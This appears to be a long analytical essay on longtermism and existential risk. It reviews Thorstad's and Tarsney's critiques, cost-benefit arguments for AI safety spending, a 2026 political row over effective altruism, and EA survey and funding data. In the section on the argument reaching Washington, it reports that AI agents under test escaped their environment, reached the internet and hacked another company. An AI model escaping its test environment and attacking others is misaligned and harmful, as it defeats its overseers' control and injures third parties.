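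For example, halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting five centuries, which is worth half a century. Halving a 2 per cent risk adds only one percentage point to the chance of getting 50 centuries, which is also worth half a century. As Harris explains in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, a high risk means the future is probably short, while a low risk leaves little to remove. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

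This greatly changes Greaves and MacAskill's figures. They assumed that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one in a trillion, which saves 100 lives if 10^14 lives are still to come. With ten billion lives per century and a constant 20 per cent risk each century, the same $100 saves 10^−12 × 5 × 10^10 = 0.05 lives. That is twice as many as $100 spent on bed nets would save, down from 4,000 times as many.

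Thorstad tests several assumptions that might restore the enormous numbers. If a project cut a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century, it would still be worth only five-ninths as much as the present century. If later centuries were better than ours, with their value growing as the square of the time elapsed, cutting only this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth 4.5 centuries like the present one. At a risk of 0.2 per cent, the same relative cut would be worth about 50,000 such centuries. So people who think the danger is very high have less reason to expect astronomical benefits from reducing it, though most of them assume the opposite.

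But the model depends heavily on the assumption that the risk stays constant. At 20 per cent per century, humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting another 2,000 years. Someone who accepts that comes close to rejecting the first step of Beckstead's argument, that humanity may survive for millions of years.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control that power. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives this period.

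Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, with a risk of *r* in each, and that every later century has a much smaller risk, *q*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and is always less than *f* × *v*. The second part can be enormous. It is the chance that the project prevents extinction this century, times the chance that humanity survives the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

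Thorstad's table shows what it is worth, in centuries, to cut a 20 per cent risk by a tenth:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

His text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but the table and formula give 16. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of one in a million, the formula gives about 16,000.

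How long the danger lasts matters as much as the safety that follows. If someone has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day this weekend, but a long life ahead if she survives, she should do a great deal to improve her odds. If the same daily danger lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does today, so she has more reason to enjoy the day.

Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short time of perils is poor. But a reader of his blog series, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, pointed out that a supporter doesn't have to be confident in the hypothesis. The reader imagined ten centuries with a 10 per cent risk in each, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. With a billion lives per century, cutting this century's risk by one part in 100 million is worth about 10^−9 × 0.9^9 × 10^15, or 390,000 lives. (The reader's own answer, 1.4 million, was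 too high.) Someone who gives this scenario only a 5 per cent chance should still value the reduction at about 19,000 lives.

At the price Greaves and MacAskill assumed for AI work, that reduction would cost $100,000, or about $5 per life. Bed nets would be the better buy only if the time of perils story had less than about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being true. Thorstad's criticisms give us good reason to doubt the story, but hardly enough to put its probability that low. The assumed price is an equally weak point in the argument.

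### What could make later centuries safe?

A risk of 0.01 per cent per century means that humanity would last about a million years on average. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to control its technology. Thorstad complains that neither of them explains how this would lower the risk that much. If countries united, for instance, governments would care about everyone instead of just their own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so uniting could make safety at most twenty times more important to their governments. This argument is rough, because risk needn't fall in proportion to concern. A treaty that governments had only slightly more reason to sign might remove a danger completely.

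Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions, this spending drives existential risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A country that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth might also deflect one towards it. And the argument is about what societies ought to spend, while people who worry about existential risk usually complain that governments spend far too little.

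Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanic eruptions, which are unlikely to devastate two planets at once. But natural risks are a tiny part of the total risk Ord estimates. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, or from a pathogen that someone could carry there. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, since a disaster might take years to reach the next one. Thorstad expects it to take many millennia to build them. If it took 5,000 years, with a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting that far. With a risk of 1 per cent per century, the chance would be 60 per cent, so this argument works much better for people who think present risks are fairly low.

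Aligned AI could make humanity safe much sooner, perhaps if a single system were put in charge of preventing disasters. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a serious gap because many of the people he criticises think AI will determine the whole future.

An AI system would have to protect us from other dangers as well as not harm us itself. The non-AI risks in Ord's table add up to about 1 in 11, and if that continued in every century, the future would be worth only about ten centuries. The system would therefore also have to prevent wars, engineered pandemics and the creation of dangerous rivals for something like a million years. Forethought's work on lock-in suggests that this might be possible, but Hanson's warning applies here too, since anyone with that much control could also impose permanent values.

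So the enormous numbers depend on AI being powerful enough to end the danger as well as cause it. People who believe this get results closer to Bostrom's than to Thorstad's, but those who expect AI to be one hazard among many, with new ones in every century, should accept much lower numbers.

### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates, beginning with Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by 10^−8 would save a hundred million lives. That is right only if the reduction gives humanity an extra 10^−8 chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even that small a chance, humanity must face a risk below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad writes 1.6). Many longtermists put the present risk about 100,000 times higher. A tiny change in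 cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole period, can therefore require an enormous change in the risk per century.

Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's claim isn't strictly false, and it is fairer to say Bostrom left out an assumption. If later centuries will be safe, lowering this century's risk by 10^−8 adds nearly that much to the chance that humanity survives a billion years. Whether Bostrom made a mistake therefore depends on whether we live in a "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by lasting safety.

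The next alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the other things that might kill everyone. Thorstad's example is an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10^16 years of life. On their highest estimate of the risk, 2 per cent per century, the programme gains 0.02 × 0.01 × 10^16 = 2 trillion years of life. Thorstad recalculates this with a total risk of 20 per cent per century:

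| Assumption | Years of life gained | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| No other risks | 2 trillion | $0.125 |
| Total risk of 20%, and the programme works in every century | 5 billion | $50 |
| Total risk of 20%, and the programme works only in this century | 1 billion | $250 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities gain a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity looked 800 times better than that on the original estimate, but looks worse on the last one, at $250. The programme could still be worth funding, because many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life. The $250 figure also assumes a total risk of 20 per cent. If the total risk were 4 per cent, the figure would fall to $50, and biosecurity would again look better than the charities.

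Thorstad's final complaint is that longtermists estimate future population from how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold, rather than from how many children people will actually have, as demographers do. In many countries, women already have fewer than two children on average. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settles at 1.66, no more than about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if humanity avoids catastrophe. MacAskill's estimate for a long future on Earth was equivalent to 50 million billion.

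This is a good reason not to treat the largest possible population as the likely one. But projecting today's birth rates over the next two thousand years is also a very long-range forecast. Thorstad answers that rising wealth, better technology and shorter working hours haven't stopped birth rates falling so far, and that children from large families often don't have large families themselves. Even so, a 1 per cent chance that he is wrong and MacAskill is right would leave 500 trillion expected lives before we allow for extinction. Thorstad's estimate also leaves out conscious computer programs, which might not follow human birth rates.

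### How later events wash out our effects

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether we can predict the effects of our actions far enough ahead for the size of the future to matter. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of political experts' predictions fell towards chance within about five years, though it stayed above chance. Tarsney knows of no comparable collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

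He focuses on attempts to put the world into a better state that lasts. Even if such an attempt works at first, its effect can disappear in two ways. Suppose campaigners win a new constitutional right. A later government may abolish it, or the country might have adopted it a few decades later without them, in which case their campaign makes no difference from then on.

Tarsney calls events that cancel an effect "exogenous nullifying events". If we prevent extinction, a later catastrophe may still kill everyone. If we fail to prevent it, another intelligent species may evolve and take our place. After either event, it no longer matters much whether we succeeded. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate *r*, the share of our effect that remains after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so *r* works like a discount rate, though Tarsney adds no pure time preference.

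He then compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that gains 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and Tarsney counts only what happens after that. In the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, he estimates that $1 million buys two trillionths of all the work humanity will do during those thousand years. His estimate of the increase in the chance of survival is deliberately pessimistic, at a hundredth of that share, or 2 in 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI implies an effect 500,000 times as large.

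In Tarsney's first model, people settle space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The longtermist option is better if the yearly rate of nullifying events is below about 0.0135 per cent, or 1.34 per cent per century. At that rate, about a quarter of the effect remains after 10,000 years. Thorstad reruns the model with settlers who spend a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on, and the limit falls to about 0.145 per cent per century.

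In the second model, humanity stays on Earth. With six billion years of healthy life each year and Tarsney's other figures, the expected gain is 2 × 10^−14 × 6 billion / *r*. It reaches 10,000 only when *r* falls to about one in 80 million per year. Without space settlement, then, a donor must be extraordinarily confident that the effect will last.

Nobody knows the rate or whether people will settle space, and this uncertainty favours the longtermist option. In the first model, the gain is roughly proportional to 1/*r*^4, because a lower rate leaves more time for the settled region to grow. If *r* is a tenth of the limit, the longtermist option is about 10,000 times as good as the health programme. A donor who gives this possibility a 1 in 1,000 chance, and expects no gain otherwise, should still value the longtermist option at ten times the health programme. But her $1 million then has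 only about a 1 in 50 million billion chance of making the difference she is paying for.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong for someone who simply maximises expected value and accepts minuscule probabilities of enormous gains. On some plausible views about the world, though, the case depends on those probabilities, which gives anyone who rejects fanaticism a reason to resist it.

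Much of this depends on Tarsney's pessimistic guess about what $1 million can do. He notes that an estimate by Todd implies an effect of one in 10 million. With that figure, the longtermist option would win even if people stayed on Earth and there were a 5 per cent chance of a nullifying event each year. Tarsney thinks doubts about whether effects last are more damaging than doubts about whether we can produce them. But his figure and Todd's differ by a factor of five million, so the money's initial effect may matter just as much.

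### When we can't tell good effects from bad ones

In Tarsney's models, our influence fades over time. A different problem, which philosophers call "cluelessness", is that our actions may have large and lasting effects but we can't tell whether these are good or bad. For example, the Roman destruction of Carthage probably changed the whole history of Europe, but Thorstad points out in *The scope of longtermism* that it is still very hard to say whether it made the world better.

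Some cases of cluelessness are fairly harmless. A driver might delay someone who would have founded a good world government, or someone who would have prevented one. She has no more reason to expect the first than the second, so she can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. Hilary Greaves uses "complex cluelessness" for the harder cases, in which we have evidence on both sides but no good way to weigh it.

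AI safety has many such cases. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful, but they may have helped to fund a company that builds dangerous systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a similar grant will either lower or raise existential risk by one in a million. If the evidence only shows that the chance of a good result is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, the expected change in risk could be anything from a rise of 0.2 in a million to a fall of the same size. With 10^14 future lives, that ranges from 20 million lives lost to 20 million saved. A larger future makes both numbers bigger but doesn't help the donor judge which is nearer the truth.

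If all effects fade, a donor should choose bed nets, because their benefits come soon. But if effects last and she can't tell the good ones from the bad, she is also clueless about the nets, which may change population, economic growth and government services for generations. She could ignore effects that nobody can foresee, and many people would find that sensible, but she would need a reason beyond expected value.

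### How many decisions does longtermism cover?

Thorstad thinks far-future effects outweigh everything else in only a small number of decisions. His best example is the $70 million American asteroid survey, because astronomers can predict impacts unusually well, extinction would certainly be permanent, and Congress knew of a practical way to find the asteroids.

He argues that most decisions are not like this, because large and lasting effects are rare. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but economists who compared the most and least heavily bombed areas half a century later found no significant difference in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Economists have found a few effects that may have lasted much longer, such as lower social trust in the African regions that lost the most people to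 the slave trade, but other researchers dispute many of these findings.

The evidence about bombing supports Thorstad's view of ordinary projects. It is less relevant to extinction, because an extinct species can't recover the way a city does when people move back. Thorstad answers that preventing one extinction achieves little if another catastrophe soon follows. Whether one would follow again depends on the time of perils hypothesis.

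He also argues that a decision-maker can choose only among options she knows about. Saving the sight of seventeen particular children on exactly the right days might change history for the better. But a donor can't identify those children, so she has to choose between ordinary charities, whose foreseeable benefits mostly come soon.

Greaves and Tarsney have suggested that longtermism might apply much more widely, even to everyday choices. If preventing extinction is valuable enough, a choice between breakfast cereals could matter mainly for the far future, because someone who buys the cheaper one could donate the savings to reduce existential risk. This argument works if reducing the risk is billions of times better than anything else. If it is only a hundred times better, as it might be on Thorstad's figures, most everyday choices will still depend on their ordinary effects. Greaves and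 MacAskill's 2021 claim doesn't extend to such choices, so their disagreement with Thorstad is mainly about the most important decisions.

### Has longtermism produced anything new to do?

In late 2025, a critic within effective altruism complained that longtermists hadn't produced any promising interventions of their own in the eight years since they named their view. The critic counted only ideas that were well supported, new since 2017, practical now or soon, and not worth doing anyway for the sake of people alive today.

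None of the proposals the critic considered passed the test. Work on existential risk was older than the word "longtermism", people had pursued economic growth and moral progress for centuries, and space settlement could wait. Some longtermists want foundations to invest their money for a century or more before spending it, but the critic argued that within 500 years such foundations would own at least 40 per cent of the world's wealth, which no society would tolerate.

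Several readers replied that longtermism doesn't have to invent new projects, because it can change which existing ones come first. For example, it might lead a donor to fund biosecurity for the sake of people who could live later, even if she believes that global health does more for people alive now. Another reader compared this to finding that a diabetes drug also treats obesity, which gives doctors a new reason to prescribe a drug they already had.

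These replies are right about what longtermism needs to show. The critic conceded that the extra spending would count if a new idea justified spending twice as much on asteroid defence, but thought Bostrom's early papers had already made that case. That fairly criticises how longtermists advertised their view, but it doesn't matter to a donor who only wants to know where to give.

One reader also suggested why the list is so short. People a thousand years ago couldn't have known what we would need, so most of their advice on how to help us would have been useless, but they could have guessed that we would want to exist.

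## Does the case for working on AI risk need the far future?

Doubts about predicting and changing the far future matter much less if there is another good reason to work on AI risk. In 2022, two well-known effective altruists argued that if AI may kill everyone within a few decades, someone who cares only about people alive today already has enough reason to try to prevent it.

### The short argument of 2022

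Neel Nanda had recently started work at Anthropic when he published *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* in February (Nanda 2022). He reduced the case to two claims: AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and biological risks have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He thought either claim could justify spending a career on the problem, and his own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 per cent.

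Nanda was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and gave people alive now much more weight than distant generations. He thought these disagreements with other effective altruists made basically no difference to what he should do. So he wanted introductions to the movement to leave out strong longtermism and astronomical waste, because a newcomer may stop listening at each extra claim.

Scott Alexander made a similar argument two months later in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (Alexander, 2022). He complained that discussions of AI often began by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He thought it would work better to tell anyone under about 50 that AI might kill them and everyone they know. He also thought longtermism rarely led to different decisions from careful thinking about the next hundred years.

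Alexander had to invent a case where longtermism would change a donor's choice. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the present generation. A longtermist would choose to remove the risk of war. Alexander doubted that donors ever face such a choice, since nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty.

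He also estimated that lowering the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million would save about 7,000 people in expectation, and that saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost about $30 million. A project that achieves the same reduction for less would therefore save lives more cheaply than those charities, even if we give no weight to future people.

Whether AI work meets that price depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1 per cent risk this century and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, that would save 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. With Nanda's minimum risk of 1 per cent, the cost falls to $1,250, and AI work saves about three times as many lives per dollar as bed nets. The costs are equal at a risk of roughly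 0.3 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours AI work, because bed nets mostly save small children with long lives ahead, and a catastrophe in 2090 would come too late to kill most people alive now.

Concern for present people can therefore justify work on AI risk, but only for someone who accepts a fairly high risk and believes that money can reduce it. One commenter told Nanda that an important problem isn't enough without a good plan, and that many people in the field think careless work could make matters worse. Another pointed out that Nanda had conceded that a reasonable person might consider global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. If longtermism is what makes AI the *most* important problem, and not just a very important one, longtermism is hardly a distraction. Nanda answered that most people who reject AI work do so because they doubt the risk, so philosophy can come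 later. That is a good reason to discuss the risk first, but it doesn't answer the second commenter's point.

### What would a government pay?

Carl Shulman also thought the case for preventing catastrophe needed no special philosophy. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), he and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, applied the method American agencies use to decide whether a road barrier or pollution rule is worth its cost. They concluded that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

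They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war gives a risk of about 17 per cent over a century, or 1.85 per cent over a decade if the risk stays constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

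Ord's 10 per cent figure for AI risk includes AI takeovers that people survive, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a risk of mass death.

They propose a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion, and assume that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has four steps:

1. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of them. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
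2. For 330 million Americans, that saves 330,000,000 × 0.00055 = 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life is $7 million. It reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At that price, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

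The programme therefore passes, with benefits about 1.6 times its cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth about $517 billion.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious, except for the fall in risk, which is a guess. Shulman and Thornley defend the guess by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

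The result changes if catastrophe is much less likely. This table assumes that the programme always removes the same share of the risk:

| Risk of catastrophe over ten years | Benefit, cautious assumptions | Benefit, preferred assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion | $400 billion |
| 0.185% | $65 billion | $805 billion | $400 billion |
| 0.0185% | $6.5 billion | $80 billion | $400 billion |

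At a tenth of the original risk, the programme passes only on the preferred assumptions, and at a hundredth it fails on both.

However, most of the money would go on defences against pandemics, with at most $10 billion allowed by Shulman and Thornley for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, each one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth $646 million, so the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 15 in a million. If the risk from AI is 1 per cent over the decade, the spending would need to remove only about 0.15 per cent of it, but if the risk is one in 10,000, it would need to remove about 15 per cent, which is a lot to expect from research and policy.

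### Where the far future changes the answer

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is only one in a million. Even removing that risk completely would be worth $646 million to Americans, so the $10 billion would be a waste. But if 10^14 people are still to come, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, removing the risk would save 100 million lives in expectation, at $100 each. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely therefore has to count the far future to justify spending on preventing it.

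Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed strong longtermism would demand far too much of people alive today. It might pay scientists large salaries to abandon any technology that carries even a tiny existential risk, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and voters would soon remove it.

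They also claim that ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would, because the most effective projects already pass a cost-benefit test and later projects have less risk left to remove. In their example, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

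This is a good argument about laboratories and disease monitoring. It is less convincing about AI, because one of the most effective ways to reduce the risk may be to slow the technology down, which could deprive people alive today of cures and higher incomes. The two views differ most on how much delay is justified. Bostrom calculates that the same fall in risk would justify a delay of just over a year for someone who counts only present people, but millions of years for a total utilitarian.

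In a reply to Alexander's post around the launch of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worried that people who heard only that AI might kill them would also notice that aligned AI might give them an extremely long and happy life. They might then want to speed AI up if they thought the danger was small enough. If AI progress slowed, they might lose interest in the risk because it would no longer threaten them personally.

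MacAskill's reply also mentioned value lock-in. Someone who cares only about the present has good reason to oppose a dictatorship she would live under, but no reason to care whether it lasts fifty years or a million, a difference that MacAskill considers enormous.

He wanted to promote both ideas, and he doubted that frightening people about AI was even the better way to persuade them. In message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities, AI ranked last among about ten risks that people wanted the government to prepare for. The tests were run before the public had much experience with chatbots, so they are weak evidence of current opinion.

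Shulman and Thornley leave longtermism a smaller role. Refuges that help survivors rebuild would save few people alive today, so they fail the ordinary cost-benefit test. But governments can also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If longtermists persuaded Americans to contribute an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. A survey provides some evidence that they could. In it, 23 per cent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and this rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. However, people who say that extinction is uniquely bad may not be willing to pay a tax to prevent it.

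Fear for the present generation may also have a drawback as a motive. The economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) implies that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they can't count on having descendants who will benefit from their investments. This weakens their incentive to pay for protection that takes a long time to work, which might explain some neglect of slow projects. The problem is much smaller for a safety measure that works within five years, since the people who pay for it would be among those it protects.

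### The argument reaches Washington

In 2022, Alexander relied on a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. By 2025, staff at 80,000 Hours thought AGI might arrive by 2030. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company. The hack was far less serious than human extinction, but it affected people alive today, and people can want to prevent another one without holding any view about the far future.

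The political dispute began in September. According to Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* ("Trump's mistaken war on effective altruism"), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that researchers there believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed.

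President Trump rejected the warnings, writing on Truth Social that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed (Mother Jones, *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026). On 14 September he told the head of the chip company Nvidia that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax. The Defense Department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner (2026) collected these statements in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, along with Trump adviser David Sacks's claim that groups linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

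The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "future hypothetical people over the living", and named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. According to ABC Color, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern for AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He described a small enlightened group restraining everyone else for their own good.

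The administration had other reasons to dislike these people. It fears losing the AI race to China, and it had already quarrelled with Anthropic because the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

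### Is the attribution accurate?

The critics are right about the money and many of the people. Open Philanthropy helped fund OpenAI, donors from the movement helped fund Anthropic at the start, and many of Anthropic's founders had ties to the movement. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is Dario Amodei's sister and is married to Holden Karnofsky. She told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism", and her brother says he isn't a member. Those statements may be sincere, but they don't change who funded and founded the company.

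The claim that Dario Amodei was a founder of the movement is much weaker. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days, but he did not found GiveWell or any of the Oxford organisations from which it grew.

It is also wrong to suggest, as the memo does, that people who fear AI must care more about hypothetical people than living ones. The clearest counterexample is Nanda, who has worked on AI safety for years mainly for the sake of people alive today, and who wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (2025) that he still identified as an effective altruist. Shulman and Thornley's calculation would justify AI spending even to a president who counted only American lives. The calculation isn't wrong just because a suspicious reader might see it as better salesmanship, given that Open Philanthropy dropped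 the label "longtermist" from work it went on doing. That complaint would be fair against someone who hid their reasons.

Fear of AI also predates effective altruism. Singer points out that in the 1950s Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned about machines overtaking us. It is harder to tell whether others who worry about AI today came to that view independently. Musk and Altman had already praised books by MacAskill and Bostrom, so their agreement with Amodei doesn't show that people reached the same conclusion separately. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at the movement's October conference in New York that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even now. He is probably exaggerating, but his view is still some evidence against the claim that the movement had little to do with it.

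Even an accurate account of where concern about AI comes from would not settle whether AI is dangerous. A columnist at Talking Points Memo, who finds popular versions of effective altruism and longtermism absurd, said he was wary because so many of the people warning about AI believe in them. He added that this does not show that AI is fine. His caution is reasonable because people who share a philosophy can share its mistakes, which is a reason to check their estimates of the risk against evidence from outsiders.

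The best criticism in the press doesn't depend on the far future. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader reprinted from The Economist, credits effective altruists with predicting the rapid progress of AI and accepts that they have a point about its dangers. But it notes that they helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, hoping that careful people would develop the technology, and so probably sped it up by creating more competition. Its main concern is that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI, which would be just as alarming if they had never considered the far future.

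## How far did these arguments move people and money?

By 2026, effective altruism's members were divided almost evenly between AI and global health, and global health has received most of the money that anyone has traced. Critics in Washington were nonetheless treating the movement as a campaign against AI.

### What members say

The best record of members' priorities is the EA Survey, a voluntary survey of people in the movement. Most editions ask respondents to rate each cause on a five-point scale, from "no resources" to "top priority". In *EA Survey 2024*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) report ratings from about 1,850 people and trace the trend back to 2015. The table adds results from Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* and, for 2022, *EA Survey* by Jamie E and David_Moss (2024).

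| Survey | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Rate each cause | Global health and poverty clearly first |
| 2019 | Choose one broad area | 41% chose the long-term future |
| 2020 | Rate each cause | Global poverty first |
| 2022 | Rate each cause | Global poverty and AI risk highest, closely followed by biosecurity |
| 2024 | Rate each cause | AI risk and global health tied |
| 2024 | Divide up resources | 37% to near-term work for people, 35% to longtermist work, 24% to near-term work for animals |

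The survey results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2019, people who cared most about AI, pandemics or nuclear war could all choose "long-term future", so that option did well. A year later, when people rated these risks separately, global poverty still came first. The 2019 figure for longtermism, 41 per cent, is a share of people, while the 2024 figure, 35 per cent, is an average share of resources, so the two don't show that support fell. Pedersen and Moss give a similar warning about 2022, when the survey team classed people as longtermist or neartermist by averaging their ratings of several causes.

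In 2024, 35 per cent of respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30 per cent said the same of global health. About 70 per cent rated AI risk at or near the top, and about 70 per cent rated global health there too, so at least roughly 40 per cent must have rated both that highly.

Highly engaged members favour longtermist causes more than other members do. In 2024, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9 per cent of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term work for people, while the others gave 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. Rethink Priorities had already found in 2020 that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement.

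At the 2020 EA Coordination Forum, leaders of the movement said on average that AI should get 28 per cent of its money and labour, and global poverty 9 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) put the actual shares at 13 per cent for AI and 30 per cent for global poverty. Many attendees worked for longtermist organisations, which may have affected their answers, but leaders at a broader meeting in 2019 had given very similar ones. These meetings can be small, and Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* had 25 respondents from a later one.

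### Where the money went

80,000 Hours also made the most detailed estimate of the movement's funding by cause, which covers 2019. The last column of the table shows which problems the most engaged members said they were working on.

| Cause | Funding | Share of funding | Share of members' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $185 million | 44% | 6% |
| Farm animal welfare | $55 million | 13% | 10% |
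| Biosecurity | $41 million | 10% | 4% |
| AI risk | $40 million | 10% | 18% |
| Building the movement, rationality and comparing causes | $26 million | 6% | 37% |
| Everything else | $69 million | 17% | 26% |

Six years after Beckstead's dissertation, AI, biosecurity and all other work on catastrophes or the long-term future received about $94 million, or 23 per cent of the total. Global health still received twice as much.

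80,000 Hours called its figures extremely rough. It averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over three years, guessed what some smaller donors gave, and left out the Gates Foundation and others who don't give in the name of effective altruism. It said global health got so much money and so few people because GiveWell attracts many donors who won't fund anything else, and because health charities could already spend large sums while the other fields were still looking for people and projects.

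The share of global health is even higher in a count that covers a longer period. In *Historical EA funding data*, Maule (2022) found $2.6 billion of grants since 2012, of which about 63 per cent went to global health. Part of the difference is that he didn't count areas such as criminal justice reform, which had received about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's money. Excluding American policy and scientific research from the 2019 estimate raises its share for global health from 44 to 51 per cent.

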